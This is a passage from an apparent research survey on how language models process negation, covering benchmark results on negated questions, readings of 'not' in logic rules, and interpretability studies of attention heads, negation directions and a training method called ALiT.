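| Model | Valid inference, plain question (yes) | Valid, negated (no) | Invalid, plain (no) | Invalid, negated (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
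| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 |

Hasan and colleagues defined a model's *competence floor* as the lower of two averages, its accuracy on the two "yes" columns and its accuracy on the two "no" columns. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to almost everything and had a floor of 0.095. This bias has little to do with negation, since only ten models exceed 0.5 even when the floor is calculated from the plain questions alone.

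The stronger models instead score lowest when the question is negated and the right answer is "yes". This resembles Flan-T5's tendency to answer "False" to any negation. But the result depends heavily on the wording of the negation. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" with the same questions using "not correct" and "not valid".

| Model | Accuracy with "in-" (%) | Accuracy with "not" (%) | "Yes" answers with "in-" (%) | "Yes" answers with "not" (%) |
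|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 58.3 |
| Average of all 29 models | 52.3 | 33.6 | – | – |

A model would produce these low scores if it ignored "not", but also if it interpreted the questions as English speakers ordinarily would. Somebody who asks "Is it not correct that she left?" usually expects "yes" from a listener who thinks she left. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but count only the literal reading as correct. On the rhetorical reading, every right answer in the "not" column reverses, and since these models always answered "yes" or "no", their scores become 100 minus the scores shown. Opus 4.7 then gets 79.2% and Sonnet 4.6 gets 82.5%, not far below their scores of about 89% and 90% on the plain questions.

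A second ambiguity affects "Is it false that ...?" The premise that a guest might be at the party leaves open whether this is probable, so the pair is neutral in NLI terms. The benchmark counts "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable?", but a statement can fail to follow from a premise without being false, so "no" is at least as sensible. "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" avoids this problem because the answer is clearly "yes".

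Gemma 4 31B's scores are almost exactly what these two ambiguities would produce. Four of the 15 question templates use invalid inferences, and half of the questions in each form are negated. A model whose only "mistake" was to answer "no" when asked whether an open claim is false or incorrect would score about 1 − (4/15 × 1/2) = 86.7%. Gemma scored 85% on the "true/false" questions, 87% on "correct/incorrect" and 100% on "valid/invalid". On "Does it follow?" and "Does it not follow?" it scored 50%, the score a model would get if it answered every plain question correctly and read every negated one as rhetorical.

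Some of the errors are not due to ambiguity. Opus 4.7 scored only 84% on the "valid/invalid" questions. Sonnet 4.6 correctly rejected, 96% of the time, the inference that two people will probably both be at a party because each of them probably will. It rejected an inference of the same form only 56% of the time when the premises described one person doing two things. Neither version contains a negation, so this failure of inference has nothing to do with "not".

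Some failures were only in the format of the answer. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model gave no clear "yes" or "no" to 61.5% of the questions, and Hasan and colleagues counted all of those responses as wrong.

### Specifying what "not" means

The intended reading can also go into the prompt. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, a study from September, used sets of rules in which "not" has more than one accepted meaning. Take two rules: A is true if B is not true, and B is true if A is not true. They fit two situations, one where only A is true and one where only B is. The answer to "Is A true?" depends on the reading:

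- **Credulous:** accept a claim that holds in at least one consistent situation. The answer is yes.
- **Skeptical:** accept only what holds in every consistent situation. The answer is no.
- **Well-founded:** a claim that rests only on a loop of negations is undefined, so the answer is "cannot be determined".
- **Negation as failure:** "not B" holds if an attempt to prove B fails. Here the attempt runs around the loop forever, so the answer is again "cannot be determined".

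The correct answers for 120 rule sets came from logic programs. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent when the prompt stated which reading to use.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
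| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

Without a stated reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on all 120 rule sets. They gave a definite answer if it was the same in every consistent situation, and otherwise answered "cannot be determined". This policy is coherent but matches none of the four readings. If a benchmark had been scored under the credulous or skeptical reading without stating it, both models would have scored 50%. Under either of the other two readings, they would have scored 75%. Both models scored 100% when the reading was stated.

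The weaker models struggled with the meaning, and some of their correct answers were accidental. A loop of three rules (A if not B, B if not C, C if not A) has no consistent situation, so "true in every consistent situation" holds trivially and the skeptical answer is yes. A model that ignored the "nots" and followed the rules around the loop would also answer yes. Qwen2.5-coder got 23 of 30 such questions right and Llama 3 got 25. Under the credulous reading, the right answer for the same rule sets is no, and the two models got only 3 and 2 right, respectively.

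DeepSeek-R1's low score on the well-founded reading is partly a failure of format. In 80% of the relevant cases it concluded "undefined" in its written reasoning, but it chose the matching option in only 26%. The errors of o4-mini were semantic. It recognized that the loop was undefined but then treated everything that depended on it as false.

Bao and colleagues also had the three weaker models only translate the rules into a formal program, then used a logic solver to apply the well-founded reading. On 44 rule sets, accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama 3. The models could therefore translate most of the rules correctly, including the negations, and went wrong mainly in working out the consequences.

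The perfect scores come from artificial rules of one fixed size, with the reasoning written out and no outside facts involved.

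## How negation is computed inside language models

A wrong answer to a negated sentence doesn't show how the model processed the "not". In 2026, several research groups studied this by tracing the effect of "not" from layer to layer and changing internal states to see whether the answer changed. They mostly used sentence completion and question answering rather than NLI pairs, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

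This limits what the results imply about entailment. These tasks have no "contradiction" label, so they can show when a model ignores negation, but not when it makes cue errors. The "not" always applies to the phrase that decides the answer, so a model could succeed with the rule "if there is a 'not', give some other answer". A model may also handle negation differently when it has to compare two sentences.

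### Sensitive but wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, wrote 162 pairs of questions and phrased each in four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One affirmative prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and its negated version replaces "indeed" with "not". Each prompt has one designated right answer, which is "frog" for the affirmative version and "dog" for the negated one. The researchers tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, none trained to follow instructions.

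They compared the models' *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every possible next word before turning them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose a model gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 14.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 |
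| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 12.0 | 11.5 | −0.5 |

*Accuracy* is the share of negated prompts in which the right answer has the higher logit. The model in the example fails, since "frog" still leads by 0.5. *Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which the difference in the last column is higher with "not" than with "indeed". The model passes here, since "frog" is about 148 times as probable as "dog" after "indeed" but only 1.6 times as probable after "not".

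Real models behaved much like this example. The last column of the table gives their accuracy with part of the model switched off. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
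| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

A sensitivity above 95% means that these models do not ignore "not", even though they get about half of the negated prompts wrong. The measure is lenient, because a shift of 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 4.5. To check that the average shift was not due to chance, Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen words in place of the answers, and they almost never found a shift as large.

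Accuracy on negated prompts may be too harsh a measure. Asked for an animal that is not an amphibian, a model could give most of its probability to non-amphibians and still rate "frog" above "dog", because that probability is spread over hundreds of animals. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 points, to between 53% and 64%. But the models also produced plainly wrong sentences, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

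### Switching off the late layers

Attention heads in a language model copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Zhou and colleagues disabled them by letting the last position of the prompt attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information. This restriction is fairly mild, because the models already gave these two positions 64% to 80% of their attention. They restricted every layer from a chosen one onward, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1.

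Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, which is direct evidence that late attention was pushing the models towards the wrong answer. The gain is slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer using the same prompts they tested on. Accuracy on the affirmative prompts stayed close to its normal level, so the gain doesn't come from a general push away from words like "frog".

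Zhou and colleagues think these heads promote words that often occur near the concept in the prompt, as "frog" does near "amphibian". This shortcut ties the negated concept to its usual associates and leads models to ignore negation, whereas the negation cue in SNLI ties the negation word to a label and leads to false contradictions.

An accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models were guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points during pretraining. The model was sensitive to "not" early on, but its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply before rising again and levelling off. Guessing would not explain the initial drop. Even with late attention turned off, about a third of the answers were still wrong, so these heads are only part of the problem.

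### Suppressing "amphibian" or constructing "not amphibian"

A model could name an animal that is "not an amphibian" by *suppression*, raising the scores of all animals and then lowering those of the amphibians. It could also do so by *construction*, first combining "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of the whole phrase, which then raises the scores of words that fit, such as mammals. Construction is closer to a compositional reading because the model represents the meaning of "not an amphibian" in a separate step before the answer.

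Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They began at the last word of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that position whether the phrase followed "not" or "indeed", so attention had already copied that information there. Either mechanism requires this first step, but so would a model that used "not" merely as a cue.

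The next two tests were meant to find the layers that bring the information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Disabling attention there around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 made accuracy drop sharply. Replacing the attention output in these layers with the output from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

To read those layers' output, they used the *logit lens*, which converts an internal vector directly into word scores, as if it were the model's final state. Attention in the middle layers raised the score of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". It also lowered some scores, such as those of "Europeans" and "european" when the concept was Europe.

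Another language model then judged the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found promoted words related to "not Y" in more than 80% of the examples and suppressed words related to Y in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction contributes more.

The gap between 80% and 30% probably exaggerates the difference. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia", and each example had 90 promoted words, only one of which had to fit. The instructions to the judging model also included a sample answer that accepted "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Counting the same words after the affirmative prompts would show how often such matches arise by chance.

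The rest of the evidence for construction comes from a few cases inspected by hand. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts with a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a model's internal vector into a few active features out of a large learned set. For 8 of the prompts, they found features that promoted fitting answers. For example, when the prompt was about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For the other prompts, the features were hard to interpret or the autoencoder missed too much of the vector.

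Construction in this sense could still rely on stored associations. "Gas" and "solid" are familiar opposites, so a model could have memorized that "not gas" goes with "solid". "Asia" has no such opposite, so the promotion of "America" is better evidence of a general operation. Invented categories would be a stricter test because the model couldn't have stored opposites for them.

### From the negation word to the answer

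Yoon and colleagues studied the same failure in a larger and more varied set of 105,048 question pairs, built from six benchmarks that cover facts, invented worlds and pictures. Among questions it first answered correctly, Gemma 3 repeated its answer under negation 61% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. Llama 3.1 was worst at 71%, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 fell in between.

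When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type, such as a city in place of a city, in 87% to 98% of cases. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

Some of these repetitions may come from the wording of the questions. Yoon and colleagues filtered out questions that were ungrammatical, had no single clear meaning, or negated only part of the original question, but they did not require a question to sound natural. Given one of their examples, "What is never the capital of India?", a model might treat "never" as a mistake and answer the question without it.

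Yoon and colleagues studied how a "not" takes effect in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using questions where the models had handled negation correctly. They replaced the information flowing between two groups of words with the information from the paired question without negation, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the old and new answers back toward its value for that paired question. A shift of 100% would mean the replacement completely undid the negation.

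Information about the negation travels from "not" to the end of the prompt mainly in two steps. It first reaches the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of" (a shift of 15.1%, peaking in layers 8 to 11), and then moves from there to the end of the prompt (21.9%, in layers 22 to 25). The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt has little effect, with a shift of 1.3%. A separate effect peaks later, in layers 28 to 31, where the model draws less information from "Spain", the word from which it would normally retrieve "Madrid".

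### A shared negation signal

Negating a question changes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues averaged this change, from the original to the negated question, over many pairs and called the result the *negation signal*, *d*. In layer 22, the changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to *d*, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

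They then subtracted the signal from the state of a negated question and let the model continue:

*h*′ = *h*<sub>neg</sub> − β*d*

Here *h*<sub>neg</sub> is the state for the negated question and β sets the strength of the subtraction. With β = 1 in layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. In layer 25, it did so in 48.6% of cases.

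The effect was much weaker in the other models. After the same subtraction in layer 24, Qwen3.5-9B returned to its original answer 12% of the time, up from 1%, while Llama 3.1 stayed at about 20%. Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama, since the effect on its preferences peaked in layer 13. When Yoon and colleagues used layer 14 and repeated the subtraction for every generated word, the preference shift was 21%, but Llama still gave the original answer only 21% of the time. A single direction therefore accounts for much of negation in the Gemma models and less in the others.

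After the signal arrives, some attention heads attend less to the word that leads to the original answer. One head in layer 31 cuts its attention to such words from 36% to 9%. Other heads attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer and raise the scores of many candidates of that kind. Finally, a set of neurons favors particular candidates within the kind, such as "Paris" among cities.

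Yoon and colleagues tested these components by resetting them to the values they had without negation. Resetting five attention heads shifted the preference back by 21%, and resetting 256 neurons shifted it back by 25%. Resetting the same number of random heads or neurons shifted it by about 2% and 0%, respectively. Resetting the five heads and 256 neurons together shifted it back by 35%.

Doubling the effect of the neurons lowered the log-probability of both the original answer, "Madrid", by 8.3, and the alternative, "Paris", by 1.1. "Paris" became more likely relative to "Madrid" only because "Madrid" fell much further. Neurons that seem to promote an alternative therefore work largely by suppressing the original answer.

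### Favorite answers and weak suppression

When a question is negated, the model's new answer depends surprisingly little on its original one. Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method Geiger and colleagues introduced, to find one part of the internal state that controls the kind of answer and another that controls which answer of that kind the model gives. Negation left the first part mostly unchanged. It shifted the second part in a similar direction for all questions of the same kind, even when their original answers differed, and that direction favored the answer the model most often gave to negated questions.

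A model's favorite answer causes no problem unless it is also the answer to be excluded. If a model's favorite city were Paris, "What is not the capital of Spain?" would pose no problem, but "What is not the capital of France?" would. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models repeated their original answer more often when it was also their favorite. This link may be partly circular, because each repetition also helps make that answer the most common one. The evidence from inside the models doesn't have this weakness, since Yoon and colleagues collected it from questions where the model had changed its answer.

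The mechanism was also active when models failed, but it was weaker. In failures, the head in layer 31 cut its attention to the answer-bearing words only from 38% to 17%. Models handled some questions correctly with one form of negation but not with another, which gives a cleaner comparison because the underlying fact is the same. For these questions, attention after negation was 8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures.

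Strengthening the components repaired some failures. Yoon and colleagues tested questions on which Gemma 3 12B always repeated the answer. Removing what five heads took from the answer-bearing words lowered repetition from 100% to 95%, while doubling the effect of the 256 neurons lowered it to 59%. So a stronger change could have led the model to give another answer in many of these cases.

It is less clear why the change was too weak. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it can't overcome an original answer with strong support, which would fit the link between confidence and repetition. But they found that the answer-bearing words supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes in any of the four models.

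### Training for a larger shift

Yoon and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that negation already makes to the model's scores, and exaggerates it more when the model was more confident. Let *z*(*x*) be the logits that the untrained model gives for the first word of its answer to the original question *x*, and *z*(*x*<sub>neg</sub>) those for the negated question. The training target is

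*z̃*(β) = *z*(*x*) + β · [*z*(*x*<sub>neg</sub>) − *z*(*x*)], with β ≥ 1

When β is 1, the target is what the model already does. The method picks the smallest β, capped at 20, for which some other word beats the original answer by a margin *m*. This margin is the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the plain question.

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 for the plain question, and 9 and 7 for the negated one. "Madrid" leads by *m* = 4 on the plain question, and negation lowers its score by 1 and raises the score of "Paris" by 1. The target scores are 10 − β for "Madrid" and 6 + β for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 4 when β is 4. If "Madrid" had started at 14 and changed by the same amount, its lead would be 8, and reversing that lead would require a β of 8.

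The model then learns to match the target while keeping its answers to plain questions:

*L* = KL( *p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *x*<sub>neg</sub>) ‖ *p̃* ) + λ · *L*<sub>orig</sub>

KL measures how far the model's probabilities *p*<sub>θ</sub> are from the target probabilities *p̃*, and *L*<sub>orig</sub> penalizes changes on the plain questions, with a weight λ of 4.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested it on new PopQA questions and the other five benchmarks. The table compares ALiT with three standard methods. "Variety" is the share of answers that differ from the most common one for that kind of question. All figures are percentages.

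| Method | PopQA: changed answer | PopQA: right kind | PopQA: variety | Others: changed answer | Others: right kind | Others: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Training on an alternative answer | 96.8 | 100 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | over 99.9 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
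| Ranking the alternative above the original | 100 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Unlikelihood training, which Hosseini and colleagues used on BERT, makes the original answer less probable without providing a replacement, and the model then often gave the wrong kind of answer. Training on a specific alternative made the model give the same answer nearly every time, an extreme form of the favorite-answer problem. ALiT avoided both faults, and its average score on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points.

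One breakdown puts ALiT's rate of changed answers at 67.1% when the original answer was not the model's favorite and 40.2% when it was. Both rates are below the overall rate of 85% or more, so the breakdown must average the questions in some other way. It still suggests that favorite answers remain a problem after training.

Gemma can also succeed in this training without learning scope. Yoon and colleagues removed questions in which the negation might cover only part of the sentence, so changing the answer at every "not" is always correct in their data. MoNLI also lacks such questions, and models trained on it failed on double negation. Testing Gemma on questions with an irrelevant "not" would show whether ALiT has taught it to change its answer too often.

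### Where the two accounts differ

Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues agree that "not" first affects the words around the concept in question, and the middle layers then carry the result to the end of the prompt. An earlier and weaker study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), also points to middle layers (4 to 6 in a small model). But switching off the heads it identified had almost no effect on an outside dataset, and the small change went in the opposite direction.

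The two accounts also agree that models that repeat the affirmative answer have usually detected the "not", but they disagree about what goes wrong afterwards. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to late attention heads that override a correct result. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the negation mechanism itself, which suppresses the original answer, though perhaps not by enough, and replaces it with one the model favors.

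The two accounts could partly describe the same heads. A late head that keeps attending to "Spain" and promoting "Madrid" is a shortcut in the first account and weak suppression in the second. But in Gemma 3 12B, removing five such heads repaired only 5% of the failures, so they can't be the main cause. Zhou and colleagues switched off all late attention, which may have removed much more than these few heads.

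The tasks may explain the rest. "An animal that is not an amphibian" excludes a whole class, so a model needs some idea of what lies outside it, and a representation like "solid" for "not gas" helps. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes one city out of thousands, so defaulting to a favorite city takes little computation and is usually correct. Which mechanism dominates may depend on what share of the possible answers the negation rules out. Running the same model on both kinds of question would test this. Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B, the closest existing comparison, but Zhou and colleagues used the version without instruction training.

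### Cue, ingredient or composition

Both groups found a direction in the model's internal state that separates negated from affirmative prompts. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found that this direction is largely shared between languages. They took 150 sentence pairs in each of four languages, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not", and averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two sentences. They then added or subtracted this direction while the model was translating a sentence.

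In six open models, adding the English direction to affirmative English sentences produced a negated translation 87% to 99% of the time, and subtracting it from negated sentences removed the negation 77% to 95% of the time. Random directions typically had no effect. The English direction also added negation to Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences 48% to 100% of the time and removed it 77% to 99% of the time. Since these languages mark negation with different words in different places, the direction can't represent only the English word "not".

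Subtracting the direction turned "unwilling" into "want" and "rarely" into "often", and reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 such cases. These are English translations of Chinese sentences that contain the ordinary Chinese negation marker, so the result shows that the direction is independent of how the model words its translation. It doesn't show that the direction covers negation without a marker, which Nguyen and colleagues left for later work.

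A single sparse autoencoder feature also controlled negation about as well as the full direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature is active mainly on the negation words themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is active on the words in a negated context, and in Qwen3.5-9B it is active on both. Successful control therefore doesn't show how abstract a feature is, because a feature that only detects negation words is enough if later layers work out the consequences.

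A shared negation direction could be part of either a lexical shortcut or a compositional computation. It is the same for "not happy" and "not finished", so it can't contain the meaning of either phrase. In INFER, the four-line program that Geiger and colleagues compared with BERT, it would correspond to the line that checks whether the pair contains "not". The next line does the compositional step, using the result to reverse the relation between the nouns. A cue model could run the same check and answer "contradiction" whenever it succeeds.

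The best evidence of a separate combining step comes from judging whether a statement is true, a task closer to inference. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to separate true statements like "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones, then applied the probes to negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

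In layers 4 to 10, the probe got almost every negated statement backwards, apparently because it detected whether the city and the country match, regardless of the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. The difference between affirmative and negated sentences accounted for most of the truth-related variation early on, relative to a direction that tracks truth regardless of negation. In layer 7, the shares were about 38% and 10%. By layer 12 both were about 33%, and in later layers the general direction had the larger share.

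The model first relates the city to the country, then adjusts the result for the negation, which is the order a compositional reading would need. An answer taken from the early layers would ignore the negation. But, as with the probes on BERT, the model may not use what the probe found. Every negated statement also had the same simple form, with the "not" covering the whole claim, so a rule that reverses the truth value at any "not" would produce the same pattern.

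### The same test for entailment

Researchers could use the negation direction to test how an NLI model handles negation, without adding any words to the input. They could extract the direction from ordinary sentences, add it to the model's representation of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and see how the predicted label changes. A model that uses the direction as a cue should move towards contradiction every time, while a model that combines it with the rest of the pair should predict the label that logic requires.

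| Premise | Hypothesis | Label before | Direction added to | Compositional reading | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is dancing. | The man is moving. | entailment | hypothesis | contradiction | contradiction |
| The man is dancing. | The man is moving. | entailment | both | neutral | contradiction |
| The man is moving. | The man is dancing. | neutral | both | entailment | contradiction |
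| The man is asleep. | The man is tall. | neutral | hypothesis | neutral | contradiction |

Unlike the first row, the second and third can distinguish the two models. They can also identify a model that the direction doesn't affect, because its label wouldn't change.

Such a study would also have to vary the relation between the words independently of the negation, because otherwise a model could pass by recognizing familiar noun pairs. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) uses NLI data designed this way, as do Rozanova and colleagues. In both, researchers can change whether the sentence frame reverses entailment without changing how the two nouns are related, and vice versa. Rozanova and colleagues found that training that made models respond better to the frame also reduced their excessive reliance on the relation between the nouns.

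Testing scope requires a further control that the completion studies lack. ScoNe supplies suitable pairs, in which a "not" sits in a clause that doesn't affect the inference. Geiger and colleagues swapped internal states between MoNLI pairs in BERT. A similar swap between a ScoNe pair of this kind and a pair with a relevant "not" would test whether the model stores the presence of a negation or what it covers. If the state from the irrelevant "not" reverses the label as well as the state from the relevant one, the model has stored only the negation's presence.
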